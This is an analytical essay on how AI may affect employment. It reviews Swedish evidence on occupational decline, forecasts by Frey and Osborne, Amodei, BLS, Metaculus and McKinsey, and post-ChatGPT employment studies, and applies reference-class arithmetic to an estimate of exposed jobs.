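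Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed workers in Sweden, where official records cover the whole population. They used old and new editions of BLS's career guide to find occupations that had lost more than 25 percent of their American jobs between 1984 and 2016, then matched these to the 1985 Swedish census, which recorded about 1,400 kinds of work. About 13 percent of Swedish employees were in an occupation that later declined. The main sample was about 877,000 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985, who would still be below the usual retirement age when the records ended in 2013.

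Edin and colleagues compared people in declining occupations with others of the same sex, age, education, county and pay in 1985. Those in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less over the next 28 years, or about 2 percent less when the comparison also accounted for industry, broad type of work and BLS forecasts from the 1980s. They lost two to six months of employment, out of an average of about 23 years. These losses are small given that employment in the declining occupations fell by roughly 18 to 33 percent relative to other occupations.

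The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation lost much more, 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of employment. Edin and colleagues explain that this is surprising because, if changing jobs were free, the worst typists would lose little by becoming cashiers, while the best would lose the most. The results suggest that changing jobs is costly, especially for low earners, perhaps because they take longer to find new work. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost employment, and government retraining for almost a tenth.

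The average loss was small partly because most people change occupations anyway. Only 29 percent of the whole sample were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, and people in declining occupations were about half as likely as others to have stayed. Sudden layoffs cost workers more. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of the paper, cite studies in which mass layoffs cost Swedish workers 4 to 6 percent of their annual earnings over the following five to ten years, and American workers 7 to 14 percent. Graetz reports that American men who are laid off lose about 1.5 years of pay when unemployment is below 6 percent and almost three years when it is above 8 percent.

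Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining, which may have limited the losses. The 2019 version found similarly modest average losses in the United States, but the estimates were less precise. The method could also understate the harm if people who left declining occupations moved into similar ones and held down pay there. When the economists excluded groups of similar occupations in which only some had declined, the estimated loss rose to between 3 and 6 percent. They also warn that a faster decline, or one that reached professionals, could cost workers more, because the declines they studied were gradual and largely spared the most skilled occupations.

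## Forecasts of job loss from AI, and how far the internet record applies

Several well-known AI forecasts describe the kind of decline that worried Edin and colleagues, a fast one that starts with office workers and new graduates. Most of the forecast dates haven't arrived yet, but there are already a few years of relevant employment data.

### From 47 percent of jobs to half of entry-level jobs

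In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. An occupation had a lower risk score if it involved handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, or dealing with people, which they thought machines did badly. They classed occupations that scored above 0.7 as high risk and added up the jobs in them.

The 47 percent is the share of people who worked in occupations above a cutoff, not an expected loss. A different cutoff would have given a different headline figure.

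Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared 70 of the scores with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in the high-risk occupations and 6 percent in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk ones. The high-risk average includes fashion models, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.98 and whose employment rose by 131 percent. Without them, employment in the high-risk occupations also fell by about 6 percent on average.

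These are simple averages, so a small occupation such as dredge operators counts as much as a large one such as forklift drivers. The 70 occupations aren't a random sample, because Broady and colleagues started from the jobs that Microsoft researchers had found most and least suited to the company's AI assistant, Copilot. Still, the low-risk group did better, which fits Atalay's finding that the scores help to rank occupations.

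The ranking may not last. Frey and Osborne scored writers at 0.04 and editors at 0.06, among the safest jobs on their list, because they doubted that machines could be creative. Microsoft's researchers have since found both occupations to be among the most suited to Copilot. Employment in both had barely changed by 2024, but the 2013 scores were a poor guide to which jobs are exposed to language models.

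In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a more alarming forecast with an earlier date. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. His later statements have varied, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In January 2026 Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". He was calmer in May, but in June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

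The 2025 forecast includes a group, a number and a final date, May 2030, but the word "could" makes it harder to prove wrong. The unemployment figure will be easier to check than the loss of entry-level jobs, because official statistics don't count those jobs separately. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, just after the earliest date in the forecast's range.

His calmer argument in May 2026 was that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. Employment then depends on demand:

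jobs afterward ÷ jobs before = growth in demand ÷ growth in output per worker

If each worker produces ten times as much, customers must buy ten times as much to keep employment level. If they buy three times as much, 70 percent of the jobs disappear. Keeping the number of urban bank tellers level would have required only about 50 percent more branches, and the number of branches grew by slightly less than that.

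Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, publicly disagrees with the scale and timing of Amodei's forecast. He wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". His prediction about the level of unemployment can be checked in July 2027.

### Official projections and crowd forecasts

BLS is as cautious about AI as it was about the web, though it now accepts that technology could advance faster than in the past, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. In its 2025–35 projections, most of the AI-related changes are in computing, media and design, business and office work, and law.

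The adjustments in an earlier set of projections, for 2023–33, were small. According to *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, BLS expected the number of insurance claims adjusters to fall by 4.4 percent and car-damage appraisers by 9.2 percent, because AI can estimate repair costs from photographs. It expected the number of paralegals to grow by only 1.2 percent. But it projected 17.9 percent growth for software developers, who are among the workers who use AI most, because it expected demand for software to outweigh the gain in productivity.

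BLS's earlier projections varied across occupations only about half as much as actual growth did. If that continues, some of these occupations will grow or shrink far more than projected. The software developer projection is the riskiest because it depends on a strong demand response.

BLS also published AI exposure ratings with its 2025–35 projections. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that it ranked 831 occupations on five outside measures. Three rate what AI could do in theory, and two use records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Copilot to do. BLS took the middle rank for each kind of measure and sorted the occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. It warns that a high rating doesn't imply job loss and a low one doesn't make a job safe. Blinder gave much the same warning about his scores, and many readers ignored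 it. The three theoretical measures are also out of date, because they assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone who registers can directly forecast the number of jobs. The site also has five forecasters with strong records who must explain their reasoning. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. The median forecast is that total US employment will be 1 percent higher than in 2025 by 2027, 0.5 percent lower by 2030 and 4 percent lower by 2035.

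BLS expects a rise of about 3 percent by 2035, so the two forecasts are 7 percentage points apart, or about 12 million jobs on BLS's count of 170.3 million in 2025. Metaculus treats the gap mainly as the effect of AI, and its forecasters' written reasons support this. But the question covers employment changes from any cause, so a deep recession in 2035 would make the forecast look right even if AI had not caused the losses.

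The forecasters considered more than exposure scores. They expect only a mild decline in the number of teachers, despite teachers' high exposure to language models, because parents and schools want a person in the classroom. They also expect robots to start displacing warehouse workers, whose exposure is low. Metaculus has a good record, but mostly on questions with shorter horizons than these.

In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. They also think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, so the 11 million is a forecast of gross rather than net loss. It will be as hard to check as Forrester's forecast of 3.3 million jobs moving abroad, because nobody counts how many people change occupation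 because theirs is declining.

### Employment since ChatGPT

In March 2026 Anthropic published a study of the American job market by McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff, the economist who had tested eighty years of BLS outlooks. They measured exposure by what people were already using AI to do. A task counted as covered if a language model could make it at least twice as fast and people often used Claude for it in their jobs. Tasks Claude did by itself got full weight, and tasks a person did with Claude's help got half.

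Computer programmers had the highest coverage, 75 percent, and data entry keyers had 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage.

Massenkoff and McCrory then compared coverage with BLS's projections for 2024–34. For every 10 points of coverage, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. At that rate, projected growth over ten years would be about 4.5 points lower for an occupation with the programmers' coverage than for one with no coverage. This compares one set of expectations with another, so it isn't evidence that AI has eliminated any jobs.

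They looked at unemployment in the government's household survey. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers has risen very slightly compared with workers who have no exposure, but the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point, which is enough to rule out a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers but not a slow increase. It can also miss people who never got a first job, since many of them have no previous occupation to record.

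Young people seem to be getting fewer jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, the rate of starting work in these occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in concluding that its product isn't causing unemployment, but the survey is public, so others can repeat the analysis.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a larger effect on the same age group. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, following between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at the same firms through June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent. In the other three fifths, it rose by about 10 percent. The headline figure of 19 percent combines the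 two:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with other jobs, which is not the same as a 19 percent fall. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, and it came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

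Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving apart at times before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it persists when technology firms are excluded. The declines are also mostly in occupations where people use AI to do the work rather than to help them do it, which we wouldn't expect if interest rates or remote work were the only cause.

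The same data allow a rough check of Amodei's forecast. If the 11 percent fall over 43 months continued at the same rate, it would reach about 22 percent by May 2030. That is a serious decline for people starting a career, but less than half of what he said could happen. Young workers in exposed occupations aren't exactly the same group as entry-level office workers, and extrapolation would miss any acceleration.

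SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. Some of these slowdowns began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so it can't have caused a slowdown earlier in the year.

Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, produced a wider measure. They estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005–19 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment had risen by 4.4 million. The researchers believe the shortfall came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

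The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and a simple extrapolation. AI is only one possible cause, and the researchers also mention high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Retail has the same kind of gap, 3.6 million jobs, and nobody has established how much of it the web caused.

France's national statistics office, Insee (2026), reported that employment had fallen over the previous two years in the sectors most exposed to AI, above all computer programming. Programming output was still growing in both France and the United States. This pattern could mean that AI is displacing workers, or that the sector had hired too many people. The French Treasury concluded that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, and added that some firms blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons.

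Surveys of firms have produced mixed results. In a euro-area survey that Banque de France (2026) analyzed, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more tended to expect faster growth in employment. But Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the same bank early in 2026 and found that they expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The two results are compatible because firms that are growing anyway may be quicker to adopt AI, as growing firms were quicker to hire abroad.

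Layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Broady and colleagues describe cuts at Oracle that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 staff while the company spends heavily on data centers for AI. If a company dismisses people to pay for AI, the jobs are gone whether or not AI can do them. Newspaper jobs also disappeared indirectly, because advertising revenue moved elsewhere.

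### The case for using the internet record

The late 1990s are the obvious precedent for a technology spreading fast in a healthy job market. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that focuses on workers' pay, notes that productivity growth rose sharply as the internet spread, while unemployment fell low enough to give most workers real raises. It argues that weak demand and employers' bargaining power have hurt workers more than technology has. It also says it found no serious wave of worry about technology and jobs in those years. Rifkin's book is an exception, but the press predictions Book and Frontani collected support the general point.

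Three features of the internet record seem to apply to AI so far. One is slow adoption. In theory, language models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Anthropic found that Claude covered only 33 percent of them. Anthropic illustrates this gap with drug refill approvals, which a model could speed up but which the researchers never saw Claude do. Laws, specialized software and the need for a person to check the result can all delay the use of AI for technically easy tasks. Americans took years to move their shopping online for similar reasons.

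Jobs also contain many tasks, which is how Sigelman explained why most jobs survived the web. McCrory argues that AI is very good at some tasks and unreliable at others that look no harder, and that Claude has not taken over all the tasks of any occupation in the government's task database.

Finally, job losses appear in the statistics before new jobs do. Esposito and Zhang report that in the computing era, between 1982 and 1998, new employers added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million a year. Each year's new firms still had about 80 percent of their original payroll jobs five years later.

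They also built a model of how AI could affect hours of work. In it, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, because firms need time to expand. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover in about seven years. Esposito and Zhang then looked at job creation and job losses in different industries up to early 2026 and found no relationship with exposure to language models. Their model predicts this, but as they acknowledge, the same result would appear if AI had no effect on employment, so it can't confirm the model.

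Other studies they cite find that business applications and registrations have risen by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI helps with starting a company. These new businesses may create jobs, but many registered companies never hire anyone. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* argues that official data can miss jobs that new technologies create.

### Reasons to expect AI to be different

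The analogy with the internet is weakest on the range of work affected. The web was best at passing on information and taking orders, so it reduced work for travel agents, order clerks and classified advertising staff, while most other office jobs changed without disappearing. Language models could in theory speed up 90 percent of the tasks in office and administrative work, as well as most tasks in computing. Displaced workers may therefore find that the jobs they would move to are also exposed. When typing jobs disappeared, a typist could become a receptionist or a customer service representative, but customer service representatives now have the second-highest coverage in Anthropic's ranking. McKinsey estimates that only about one in seven workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining, which suggests that easy moves are already scarce.

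A manageable loss of jobs could become harmful if it happened faster, even if the same number of jobs disappeared in the end. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, modeled displaced workers passing through a retraining system that can take only so many people a year. He compared two paths to the same final level of automation. Automation rises from 10 to 90 percent of that level in 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. In the model, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good on the slow path, compared with 26 percent on the fast path, where workers wait longer for retraining and many enter the same new occupations at once, which lowers pay there.

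He set the model to match what happens to displaced American workers now, so the 8 percent isn't a prediction. The 26 percent depends on how quickly governments and firms can expand retraining, and he tried only a limited range of capacities. But the mechanism is plausible, and the web's history offers little evidence against it. Travel agents lost jobs quickly, but there were only 135,000 of them in 2000, few enough for the rest of the economy to absorb.

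Whether AI is spreading that fast depends on what counts as use. Levy Yeyati cites research that workplaces have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use it. But Metaculus reports that only 15 percent of workers used AI daily in May 2026. Jobs are lost when an office reorganizes around a tool, which is much harder than trying it.

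AI is also improving much faster than the web did. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. It reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks, from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. An improved booking site still only took bookings, but an improved model may be able to do another part of the job. Employment data up to mid-2026 therefore largely reflect what employers did with weaker models. This makes Anthropic's study less reassuring, although somebody still has to catch the failures of a model that completes 27-hour tasks only half the time.

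The strongest argument against applying the internet record to AI is that AI might also do the new jobs. In the computing era, people filled those jobs because computers couldn't do them. In Esposito and Zhang's model, people still get some of the new work, because developing and maintaining new products requires hired workers. Amodei's phrase "general labor substitute" implies that AI could do much of that work too. Metaculus forecasters expect a growing share of the largest companies to operate with as few workers as small businesses once typically had. One of them thinks that new jobs and extra demand will limit the losses until about 2030, but that AI will be good enough to outweigh both by 2035.

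Employment figures cannot yet show how far the internet record applies to AI. The record is a good guide to how people misread exposure scores and probably to how slowly firms will reorganize over the next few years. It is a much weaker guide to the 2030s, because employment recovered only where there was still work that people did better than machines. Evidence that new firms were growing without hiring would be a better warning of job loss than another high exposure score.

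### Turning one exposure figure into a number of jobs

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge what is likely in a new one. Anthropic's most exposed quarter of workers makes a convenient example. A quarter of 170.3 million jobs is about 42.6 million. That is a count of people whose work AI already touches, and it becomes a forecast only when someone supplies a loss rate:

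jobs lost = jobs in exposed occupations × share of such jobs that disappeared in past cases

The offshoring rates are the gains and losses that Ozimek found, divided by the size of Blinder's groups. That gives a fall of about 2.4 percent for the most offshorable group and a rise of about 4.5 percent for the top two groups together. The fall could be larger, because Ozimek could match only some of the occupations in the most offshorable group. The rates for travel agents and newspapers come from BLS counts. The table also includes Atalay's estimate for the highest possible automation score, which is a fall in share of employment, not in the number of jobs.

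| Reference class | Change over about ten years | Applied to 42.6 million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Blinder's two most offshorable groups | +4.5% | 1.9 million gained |
| Blinder's most offshorable group only | −2.4% | 1.0 million lost |
| Highest automation score, 2010–19 | −12.2% | 5.2 million lost |
| Travel agents, 2000–10 | −38.7% | 16.5 million lost |
| Newspaper publishers, 2000–10 | −41.9% | 17.8 million lost |
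| Newspaper publishers, 2004–14 | −46.9% | 20.0 million lost |

The same exposure figure gives estimates from a gain of 2 million jobs to a loss of 20 million (12 percent of all American jobs). The newspaper rate over 25 years, 82 percent, would give a loss of 35 million. These are not forecasts of unemployment, because many displaced workers would find other jobs, as former shop workers and typists did.

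The lower rows have a selection problem. Travel agents and newspapers are famous because they collapsed, so choosing them favors large losses, and the web wasn't the only cause of those losses. Blinder's list and the automation scores are fairer tests in one respect, since economists made them before the outcomes were known. But offshoring replaced American workers with lower-paid workers who still had to be hired, trained and managed. A copy of an AI model needs much less of that, so the top rows could easily be too optimistic.

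A more sensible estimate mixes the cases. Suppose that some of the 42.6 million jobs go the way of travel agents and the rest hold steady:

jobs lost = 42.6 million × share that follow travel agents × 38.7%

The loss is 1.6 million jobs if the share is 10 percent and 8.2 million if it is half. Handel found that occupations shrinking by a quarter or more per decade held only 9 percent of jobs between 1999 and 2018, so 10 percent is a reasonable starting point for ordinary technological change. It is probably too low for jobs picked for their exposure to AI.

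If all the losses fell on this quarter of workers and none of them found other work, the gap of 12 million jobs between the Metaculus and BLS forecasts would require a share of about 72 percent. The losses could also be spread over many more occupations, each shrinking less. Either way, the Metaculus forecasters expect something much closer to what happened to travel agents than to what happened to the jobs on Blinder's list.
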